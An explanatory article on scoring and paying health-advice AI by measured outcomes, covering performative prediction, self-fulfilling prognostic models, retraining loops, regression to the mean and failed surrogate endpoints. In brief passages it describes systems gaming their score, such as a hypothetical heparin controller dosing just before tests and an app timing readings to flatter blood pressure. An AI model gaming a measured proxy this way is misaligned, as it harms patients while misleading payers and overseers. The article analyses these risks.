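# Can health-advice AI be optimised for measured outcomes without harming its users?

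## What does it mean for advice to change the outcome it is scored on?

A health-advice system is software that recommends actions affecting a person's health, either to that person or to their clinician. Examples include a phone app that suggests a walk, a chatbot that coaches someone through a diet and a program that recommends which patients a doctor should treat first. Some leave the decision to a professional, while others barely involve one. TechTarget's *Why providers can't get paid for using clinical AI tools* describes both kinds for high blood pressure. Assistive software monitors a patient's readings between visits and drafts dose changes for a clinician, while autonomous software sends the changes to the patient with very little clinical involvement.

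Health insurers have begun to pay for such software by results. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, published a roadmap for AI in medicine. It proposes outcome-based payment for AI-enabled management of chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*). The roadmap is not binding (National Law Review, *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*), but CMS already pays this way on a smaller scale. Its ACCESS programme opened on 5 July 2026 for organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions. They earn their full fee only if patients' measurements improve or reach a target. According to Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* (2026), 160 organisations have enrolled.

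Paying for results makes some sense, but results are hard to interpret when the advice is meant to change them. If a user's blood pressure falls after six months of advice from an app designed to lower it, the fall alone does not show whether the app caused it or whether the user's arteries are healthier.

### Forecasts and advice

A rain forecast does not affect whether it rains. The forecaster gives a probability, and the next day anyone can compare it with what happened. A good record over many days is evidence of a good forecaster.

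Forecasts about people can change what happens, and economists worried about this long before computers made forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity and so disturb what it forecast. He thought this made economic forecasting impossible, and he distinguished social events from natural ones on that ground. Similarly, when a traffic app predicts that a road is clear, drivers take that road and it fills. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts once people act on it.

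Doctors make predictions in order to influence the outcome, although for Morgenstern's economist that influence was a nuisance. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a patient at risk of some condition, and treats a timely prediction as a means of preventing it. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents a heart attack, the warning has served its purpose even though the predicted heart attack didn't happen. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) concludes that when AI changes a clinical decision, that change is an intervention on the patient, much as a drug is, and working out its effect on the patient is a problem of cause and effect.

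Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also show that a predictive model with influence can score well in two ways. It can fit the world as it is, which they call learning, or change the world so that its predictions do better, which they call steering. Unlike a forecaster, an adviser is supposed to steer. A blood pressure app steers when it gets people to take their tablets, but also when it prompts them to measure their blood pressure only at the calmest hour of the day. Both lower the recorded pressure, and someone who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart.

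### The terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to recommend to whom. It can be as simple as "suggest a ten-minute walk to anyone who has sat still since lunch" or as complex as a large neural network. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains why the policy deserves more attention than predictive accuracy. A model's accuracy in forecasting patients' outcomes is measured under the treatment policy that doctors followed when the data were collected, but the paper argues that its value depends on what happens to decisions and patients once doctors start using it. An accurate model can even do harm by helping to bring about what it predicts, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes.

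The *score* is the number used to train, select, pay for or judge a system. The *measured outcome* is the recorded health result that enters the score, such as a blood pressure reading or a questionnaire total. That result is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the health result that matters. For example, people lower their blood pressure mainly to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but those take years to occur, while a cuff can measure blood pressure in a minute.

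*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of how far a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Hospitals infuse heparin to stop blood from clotting, and they check the dose with a laboratory test of clotting time. Suppose a learning system controls the infusion and is rewarded for good test results. It might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. The results would look fine, but the patient's clotting would fluctuate between tests. The paper said that such problems were still theoretical in medicine in 2019, though other researchers had already seen them in test environments.

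Suppose the outcome is one person's systolic blood pressure six months from now (the upper number in a reading, in millimetres of mercury, mmHg). Y(1) is what it will be if she gets the advice, and Y(0) is what it will be if she does not. The *treatment effect* for her is Y(1) − Y(0). For blood pressure, a negative effect is an improvement.

She will either get the advice or go without it, so only one of the two outcomes will happen. The other is the *counterfactual outcome*, what would have happened to the same person under different advice or none. *A Definition of Causal Effect*, a set of UC Davis course notes that follows Hernán and Robins's standard textbook *Causal Inference* (2020), illustrates the idea with Zeus's extended family, twenty people with a life-threatening disease, some of whom receive a new heart. Saying that the transplant saved a particular relative means that he lived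 with it and would have died without it. We can observe that he survived, but not that he would have died without the transplant.

The effect of advice is easier to estimate for a group than for one person. If chance decides who gets the advice, the average outcome among people without it estimates what the others would have averaged without it. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). *NudgeRank* (2024) reports such a comparison for a system that sends personalised prompts to exercise. Over 12 weeks, the system sent daily prompts to 84,764 randomly selected users of a health app called Healthy 365 and none to a control group. Those who got prompts took 6.17% more steps a day than the control group.

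In a much more flattering comparison from the same study, users who opened three or more prompts walked an average of 4,445 steps a day, 78% more than the 2,491 walked by users who opened none. People who already walk a lot may also like opening messages about walking, so this gap does not measure the prompts' effect.

### How a score acts on a system

The most direct route is training, in which the developer feeds the score back into an algorithm that adjusts the policy to raise it. HeartSteps, a research app that suggests short bouts of activity, uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and shifts towards those that led to more reward. The reward depends on how many steps the person takes in the half hour after a moment when the app could have sent a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early results for eight people, who wore a step tracker for a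 week without suggestions and then began to receive them. Seven of the eight walked more afterwards, and the average gain was 125 steps per half hour. These results are encouraging, but they don't include Y(0), the number of steps the same people would have taken over the same period without suggestions. The first week is used as a substitute, so the measured gain also includes the effects of anything else that changed after that week, such as the weather or a new job.

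Selection doesn't require a system to learn from its users. A developer builds several versions, compares their scores and keeps the best. Suppose twenty versions of a blood pressure app differ in small ways, and one happens to ask for readings at a time of day when pressure runs low. If the developer chooses by recorded pressure, that version has an advantage, even though no one designed it to lower the readings and it hasn't adapted to anything.

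Developers of clinical AI often choose between models using a measure that takes no account of treatment. Joshi and colleagues say the usual measure is how well a model sorts old cases, and they object that this does not measure the effect of using the model. They add that the choice of patients in the data is also a problem. One model looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common, but developers can only check its answers in patients who also had an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors do not order those scans at random, so a version that does best among scanned patients may do worse among unscanned patients, the group that contains the missed cases.

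When an insurer pays a company by its patients' results, the people who design the software, market it and decide whom to enrol take the score into account, even if the software never does. In ACCESS, the organisation takes each patient's starting measurement. A typical target for high blood pressure, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, is a reading 10 mmHg below the starting measurement, or one that meets clinical guidelines. CMS then compares the share of the organisation's patients who met their targets with a minimum that rises each year.

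All of this can apply to a single product at once. A company paid based on blood pressure readings has good reason to choose between versions of its product by those readings and to train on them too. In each case, *incentive* here means only that doing something raises the system's score, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Where a fall of 12 can come from

Suppose a service reports that its users' average blood pressure has fallen. Part of the fall might have happened anyway, and part may be the treatment effect. The service may also have changed how it measures the outcome or whom it includes in the average.

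In an invented example, a thousand people with a mean blood pressure of 150 mmHg join a blood pressure service. Without the service, their mean six months later would have been 145. The advice brings the true mean down to 143. But the way the service collects readings makes them too low, so it would record a mean of 140 if it measured all thousand people. By then 300 of them have quit, and the recorded mean for the remaining 700 is 138.

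| Mean systolic pressure | mmHg | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At entry, all 1,000 | 150 | | |
| Six months on, without the service | 145 | −5 | Would have happened anyway |
| Six months on, with the advice | 143 | −2 | Treatment effect |
| As the service would record it for all 1,000 | 140 | −3 | How the outcome is measured |
| As recorded for the 700 who stayed | 138 | −2 | Who is counted |

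The service recorded 150 at the start and 138 at the end, so it honestly reports a fall of 12, but only 2 of the 12 is benefit.

In symbols, write B for the mean at entry, M for the mean that the service would record if it measured everyone, and R for the mean that it reports. With Y(0) and Y(1) now standing for group means,

R − B = [Y(0) − B] + [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [M − Y(1)] + [R − M].

This is true of any numbers, since the terms in the middle cancel. The service has only R and B, so it knows that the four brackets add up to −12 but, without further evidence, it knows nothing about any one of them. If the invented figures were changed so that the advice raised the true mean from 145 to 147 and flattering measurement took off 7 instead of 3, the service would still record 140 for everyone and 138 for those who stayed. It would publish the same fall of 12, even though its users would be 2 mmHg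 worse off than if they had never signed up.

Real studies show that the invented proportions are plausible. Blood pressure tends to fall after people join a programme, partly because they often join after a high reading and the next one is usually less extreme (regression to the mean). *Effect of Smartphone-Based Lifestyle Coaching App on Community-Dwelling Population*, a randomised trial, followed people with moderate metabolic abnormalities for 24 weeks. Systolic pressure fell by about 7 mmHg in the group that used the app alone, which a company could have advertised, but it fell by about 11 mmHg in the control group. Neither group with the app differed significantly from the controls at any follow-up.

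Persell and colleagues randomised 333 adults with uncontrolled hypertension to an AI blood pressure coach or to a plain tracking app, both with home monitoring, and 297 completed six months. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* reports that blood pressure ended up 2.0 mmHg lower in the coached group than in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. The coach may therefore have helped a fair amount, or not at all. An effect of about 2 mmHg is hard to detect even in a randomised trial with several hundred people, and in a before-and-after report, changes several times larger can hide it.

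In *Relationships Between Blood Pressure Reduction, Weight Loss, and Engagement*, Branch, Rikhy and colleagues (2022) studied an AI hypertension programme from Lark Technologies, where they all worked. They measured the change in blood pressure among 864 participants who had reached at least their third month, so the average leaves out people who quit in the first few weeks. This loss of participants, called attrition, matters most when the people who leave are doing worse than those who stay. In the invented service, the 300 people who quit would have averaged nearly 145 on the same flattering measurements, compared with 138 for the rest.

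What a payer gets for its money depends on which line of the table it uses as the baseline. The ACCESS targets use the patient's entry reading or a guideline, so a fall that would have happened anyway can earn the fee. In May 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI, 2026) gathered health-system, insurance and technology leaders to discuss payment for clinical AI, with hypertension as the worked case. TechTarget reports that one principle from the meeting was that providers should be paid for AI only where it improves on current care. For the invented service, that makes the baseline 145, against which even a complete set of honestly reported readings would show a fall of 2.

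CMS may randomly assign a small share of the people who try to enrol in ACCESS to a control group for comparison, with their ordinary Medicare care unchanged. But CMS describes that group as a way to judge the whole programme, and each organisation's fee still depends on whether its own patients meet their targets.

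## Can a model predict outcomes well and still harm patients?

A blood pressure service's score at least measures its users' health. Many clinical systems are instead scored on the accuracy of their predictions, which is further removed from health. A model estimates each patient's chance of some outcome, such as living another six months or having a heart attack, and doctors use the estimate to decide whom to treat. Those decisions can harm patients in ways that make the model's predictions more accurate, so the most accurate model is not necessarily the best one for patients.

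### Discrimination and calibration

Accuracy can mean two things here. One is *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks patients who go on to have the outcome above those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

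*Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome happens. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of dying, about 30 in every 100 of them die. A model can rank patients by risk well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If it reports exactly half of each patient's true risk, it ranks patients as well as the true risks would, but its probabilities are too low. If it gives every patient the average risk, its probabilities are right on average, but they don't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

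### The radiotherapy example

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., *Patterns*, 2025) begins with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives all its end-stage patients palliative radiotherapy, meant to ease the disease rather than cure it. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. Researchers then use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing.

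Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it helped and still gives it to patients who don't benefit.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The model is trained on records from when everyone got radiotherapy, so it predicts 70% survival for the slow group and 50% for the fast group. If the centre then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, the fast group loses radiotherapy and 20 more of its patients die within six months. Survival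 in the slow group stays the same. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the model ranks the slow group higher, and the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if some group of patients has worse expected outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, though the term more often means that a prediction causes the outcome it predicts.

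The paper then proves when a model is self-fulfilling and when it is harmful, in a simplified setting where the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature each take only two values. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve the treatment for the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall, so the model is self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if the new policy withdraws the treatment from a group that benefited from it, or gives the treatment to a group that it hurts. The model is therefore both self-fulfilling and harmful if a hospital used to treat everyone and now withdraws a helpful treatment from the patients with the worse prognosis.

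These conditions don't include the model's accuracy on past patients. A developer could find that the model predicts very well on records from ten other hospitals, and it could still cause harm. Past neglect can even make a harmful prediction more accurate. If doctors have given some group poor care, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for that group, and a hospital that treats only promising cases will then give those patients even less care.

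### What a change in the AUC means

A rise in the AUC is not always bad news, however. In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups means either that the group with the better prognosis has improved or that the other has got worse. The direction depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now, as the paper's results show:

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
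|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre belongs in the first row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer these rules for checking afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper evaluation. They do not recommend them for evaluating new models. The rules also depend on the simple setting, but few hospitals treat everyone or no one before a model arrives, and most models use more than a single binary feature.

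### Why lasting calibration can mean that nothing changed

A calibration check would have shown that something was different at the radiotherapy centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. However, the paper proves that, in its setting, a model that remains calibrated after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, which is a reason for hospitals not to insist on such models.

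The argument is short. Write 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. For any group of patients,

change in survival = (new treatment − old treatment) × treatment effect.

For the fast group, the change in survival is (0 − 1) × 20, a fall of 20 percentage points. A model calibrated on the old data gives a prediction for each group that equals the group's old survival rate. If the model is still calibrated after deployment, that prediction also equals the new rate. The change is then zero, so one of the two factors on the right must be zero. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to its survival.

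The proof works only if each prediction applies to just one group of patients, which is guaranteed when the only feature has two values. With more features, a model could give two different groups the same 50% prediction. If doctors then withdrew a treatment from both, survival might rise by 20 percentage points in one group and fall by 20 in the other. If the groups were the same size, half of these patients would still survive, so the model would look calibrated even though its use had changed who lived. The paper leaves these more complex settings to later work.

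To choose whom to treat, the centre needed two predictions for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without. These would have shown a gain of 20 points for the fast group and none for the slow group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that make both predictions, but these models are harder to build because they need either large randomised trials or observational records in which researchers can account for every important reason why only some patients got the treatment.

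### When a good warning looks wrong

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If doctors begin to treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients do better than predicted and the model's AUC falls. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Its hypothetical model predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. When the model flags a patient, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone at once. If this works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

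Suppose that 40 of every 100 flagged patients would develop low blood pressure without early treatment, but only 10 do with it. The model's 40% prediction is correct for untreated patients, but an ordinary evaluation compares it with the 10% rate after treatment, so the model appears to overestimate risk fourfold. It would appear even less accurate if the treatment worked better. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose trust in such a model and stop using it. They suggest recording how often staff follow its recommendations, because a model that seems inaccurate when staff usually follow it could be working well.

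A falling AUC can mean that the model is saving lives, but it can also mean that the patients are different or that the model was poor to begin with. During the first wave of COVID-19, hospitals saw their sepsis alerts change as the patients changed, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency and found that it focuses monitoring on predictive performance. A regulator who relied on that monitoring could approve of the radiotherapy model and withdraw the sepsis model.

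### What retraining does

When a model's accuracy drops, developers usually retrain it on newer data. If the model has changed the outcomes, retraining can make things worse. Suppose staff treat sepsis patients early whenever the predicted risk is above 20%, and the hospital retrains the model on its latest patients. In those records only 10% of the flagged patients developed low blood pressure, so the new model predicts 10% for similar patients and the alerts stop. Without early treatment, the rate returns to 40%. The next model is trained on those untreated cases and predicts 40%, so the alerts resume. This cycle continues for as long as the hospital keeps retraining this way.

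Retraining can instead make a mistake permanent when predictions are self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they go without ECMO and die. The hospital then retrains the model on records that include these deaths, and the new prediction is 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the records couldn't show this because none of the patients receives ECMO.

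The theory of performative prediction describes both patterns. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set it out in 2020 in *Performative Prediction*, an earlier paper with the same main title as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. A model has adjustable parameters θ, and deploying it produces a distribution D(θ) of patients and outcomes. A loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a case Z, for example by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the cases that arise once it is in use:

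PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model itself produced, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. Stability doesn't guarantee optimality, because it depends only on how well other models predict outcomes that the current model helped to bring about, not the outcomes that would have occurred if those models had been in use.

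Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. Suppose that the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model that predicts 70% raises the chance of heads to 74%. Retraining gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and so on until both settle at 75%. This is the stable model, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, which raises the chance of heads to only 76.7%. The prediction is too high, but the error falls to about 0.183 because the prediction has made the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

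Retraining converged in this case because the predictions affected the coin only weakly. The general theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it forms a bowl without sudden changes of slope. The constant β limits how quickly the slope can change, γ is the least curvature the bowl can have, and ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move for a given change in the model. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable model. If any of these assumptions fails, it may never converge. Under similar conditions, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε.

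Treatment thresholds violate the assumption about ε. When a prediction moves from 19% to 21%, a patient may go from no treatment to full treatment, which can change the outcome a great deal. The 2020 paper includes a simplified version of the sepsis problem, in which the event always happens if the prediction is below one half and never happens otherwise. With each retraining, the model switches between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and no stable model exists.

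Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm allowed to choose at random among several predictors can efficiently find predictions that are calibrated against the outcomes they influence, even when those outcomes jump in response. But in the worst case, he shows, a predictor can be stable and pass every calibration test, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already warned that stable models can be far from optimal, and developed methods for reducing performative risk directly.

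### Stable and optimal for whom?

Lower performative risk need not help patients, though, if the loss measures only prediction error. Suppose the radiotherapy centre retrains its model after a year of treating only the slow group. The new model, B, predicts 70% survival for the slow group and 30% for the fast group. The centre then lowers its treatment threshold from 60% to 40%. With the original model, A, it would now treat everyone, because A predicts 50% survival for the fast group. But the centre has replaced A with B, so the fast group still gets no radiotherapy.

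| With a 40% threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, slow and fast groups | 70% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| Who gets radiotherapy | Everyone | Slow group only |
| Actual survival, slow and fast groups | 70% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| Average squared error | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Deaths within six months, out of 200 | 80 | 100 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on the patients they affect, and both are stable, so the centre could retrain either one every year and see no reason to change it. Yet 20 more people die under B. Stability doesn't distinguish between the models, and a centre that chose by performative optimality would pick the worse one. B has the lowest squared error any model could achieve here, because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where 30% survive than in one where half do.

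Perdomo notes that the loss can be changed to reward good outcomes instead of accurate predictions. If it counted deaths, A would score better than B. But such a loss creates an incentive to steer people, which has its own risks. Retraining also couldn't use it to choose between the models, because the number of deaths in last year's records is the same whichever model the centre tests against them. To prefer A, the centre would have to know how many patients would have lived under A, and B's records contain no patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy.

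Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out another gap in the theory in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024). The 2020 framework compares deployed models only with one another, never with a hospital that deploys none, so it cannot define the effect of deployment. This matters to anyone deciding whether to use a model at all.

### A simulation with hospital records

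In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan tried to estimate how much damage retraining could do. Their models used 130,000 critical care admissions from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess, a medical centre in Boston, to predict death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days of intensive care. They simulated what would happen to the models if hospitals acted on the predictions and later used the altered records. ACP Internist reports the results for three scenarios.

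In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly left unflagged. In the second, the hospital used a kidney injury model and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, even though the hospital had never used it. Using the kidney injury model had prevented kidney injuries and some of the deaths that tend to follow them, which changed the link between patients' early signs and their survival. In the third, the hospital introduced both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

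The wide ranges are a reason for caution. The study used real admissions but simulated the effects of acting on the predictions, so the losses depend on what the researchers assumed about clinicians and treatments. It also measured the models' accuracy, not patients' health. Lower specificity is still a problem because it means more false alarms. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior authors, also mentions unnecessary tests and higher spending. But Eskenazi, in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, quotes him as saying that "we should not view predictive models as unreliable". He argues that they need regular maintenance and monitoring, like other medical tools. The team recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected, because developers otherwise cannot distinguish patients who were never in danger from those saved by a warning.

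### How common are the harmful cases?

The proofs show that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible, but not that hospitals use many of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues partly addressed how common such models might be with a numerical experiment. They varied the size of the treatment effect, how much it differed between groups and the other quantities in their setting, all within ranges they considered reasonable. They found harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups, and also when they kept only treatments that help on average, as most approved treatments do. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients were worse off. They describe the circumstances in which such cases occur as "common".

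Independent experts accepted the main argument but questioned how widely it applies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said that the National Health Service did not yet use such AI models very widely. Its decision support tends to accompany equipment such as MRI scanners, where the software helps with diagnosis or speeds up image processing. He thought the problem was less acute there because a scan is meant to find something already present, and clinicians would probably follow their existing procedures afterwards. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology noted that more complex scenarios still needed study, a point also made in the paper.

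The numerical experiment doesn't answer Simpson. He was talking about how often doctors ration treatment by predicted outcome, and the experiment is about how easily harm arises once they do. The paper does offer some evidence on his point, citing the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is intended to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The score shows that doctors already use predictions in this way, but not that these patients would have lived longer with more treatment. The paper also calls the misuse of prediction models for treatment decisions "far too common" in medical research and guidelines, though it doesn't estimate how many patients this affects.

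Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, gave the example of a hospital that builds a model to find patients who are likely to recover poorly from a knee replacement, so that it can offer them intensive rehabilitation. Therapists are scarce, so the hospital gives the places to the patients with the best predicted recovery instead. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and less encouragement, and they recover slowly, as the model predicted. A coaching app could make the same mistake if it reserved its human coaches for the users most likely to succeed. Its predictions would look accurate even if coaching would have helped the other users. To find out whether it would have, the developers would need to compare those users with similar users who got coaching regardless of their prediction, ideally through random assignment.

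## How can a measured outcome improve when health does not?

Scoring a system on its users' health, instead of on how well it predicts their health, avoids some of these problems. But a recorded result can still improve much more than health does, even if nobody intends it, as with the invented service and its 1,000 users.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean accounts for some of the fall in blood pressure after people join a programme. A bad night's sleep or a rush to get to the clinic may have raised the reading that led them to join, and neither is likely to recur at the next appointment.

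If first and second readings have the same mean and the same spread across the population, the size of the drop depends on the correlation between them:

expected second reading = population mean + correlation × (first reading − population mean).

Suppose the mean reading is 135 mmHg and the correlation between first and second readings is 0.7. A first reading of 155 is 20 above the mean, so the expected second reading is 135 + 0.7 × 20 = 149, a fall of 6 mmHg with no treatment.

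The formula for regression to the mean comes from ordinary linear regression. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, which concerns early trials without a control group, shows that the effect must appear whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. It also occurs outside medicine. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives a version of Francis Galton's classic example, in which parents who are 2 inches taller than average have children who are only 1.4 inches taller than average.

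These falls can earn money, because a fall of 10 mmHg is a typical target in Medicare's ACCESS programme. If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, about 35% of people who start at 155 will have a second reading of 145 or lower without any treatment.

The formula also predicts larger falls for people who start higher, such as a drop of 12 for someone who starts at 175. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs found the largest falls in patients with the highest initial readings, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in them. The pattern disappeared under more suitable statistical methods. A system that learns from its users' readings could make the same mistake. If it suggested a breathing exercise after every unusually high reading, the next reading would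 usually be lower, and the exercise would seem to work even if it did nothing.

Taking more readings before the programme starts reduces the problem. If any two readings correlate at 0.7 and the average of two is 155, the expected next reading is 151.5, a drop of 3.5 instead of 6. If 155 is the average of three readings, the expected drop is 2.5. Comparison with a randomly chosen control group corrects for the remaining drop, because the control group's readings regress by the same amount.

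Two blood pressure readings can be closely correlated and still classify some people differently. *Factors associated with hypertension prevalence, unawareness and treatment among Costa Rican elderly* reports a correlation of 0.88 between two systolic readings. Yet about 10% of participants had high blood pressure on the first reading but not on the second, while 5% had it only on the second. A programme that enrolled people on the first reading alone could have recorded that 10% as improved just by measuring them again, without any change in their health.

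### When a better number means worse health

A treatment can also produce a real improvement in a measurement and still harm the patient. When a trial uses a proxy to judge a treatment, researchers call the proxy a *surrogate endpoint*.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example of a surrogate that failed. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly. It therefore seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths, and CAST began testing this in 1987.

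The trial gave encainide or flecainide to 755 patients who had frequent extra beats after a heart attack, and a placebo to 743 others. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the investigators stopped the trial after an average of 10 months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, so a clinic paid for reducing them would have been paid despite the higher risk of death. Investigators stopped a second trial, of another drug of this kind, in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

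ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested a surrogate with a more plausible link to health. It enrolled 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and measured their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in half the patients (the intensive group) and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the rest (the standard group). *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that blood sugar fell much further in the intensive group, but that 257 patients in that group died, compared with 203 in the standard group. That is roughly one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, two years early.

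*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two other large trials of intensive treatment, ADVANCE and VADT:

| Intensive compared with standard treatment | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c at the end | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Patients with severe low blood sugar | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |
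| Deaths from any cause | 22% higher | 7% lower (not significant) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |

The intensive-treatment groups in the diabetes trials ACCORD and ADVANCE both ended with an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of 6.4%. Anyone judging the two programmes by that figure would rate them equally, although only ACCORD's significantly raised the death rate.

Researchers still disagree about why the ACCORD patients died. They suspected low blood sugar early on, but *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* describes later analyses in which the independent predictors of death included a high HbA1c at the start and existing nerve damage. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis that adjusts for patients switching treatment, concludes that the therapy protected patients. Lower blood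 sugar may therefore be good for many people with diabetes. But the comparison between the groups as assigned is the relevant one for a system rewarded for lowering HbA1c, because it measures what happened to patients when doctors pursued an HbA1c target.

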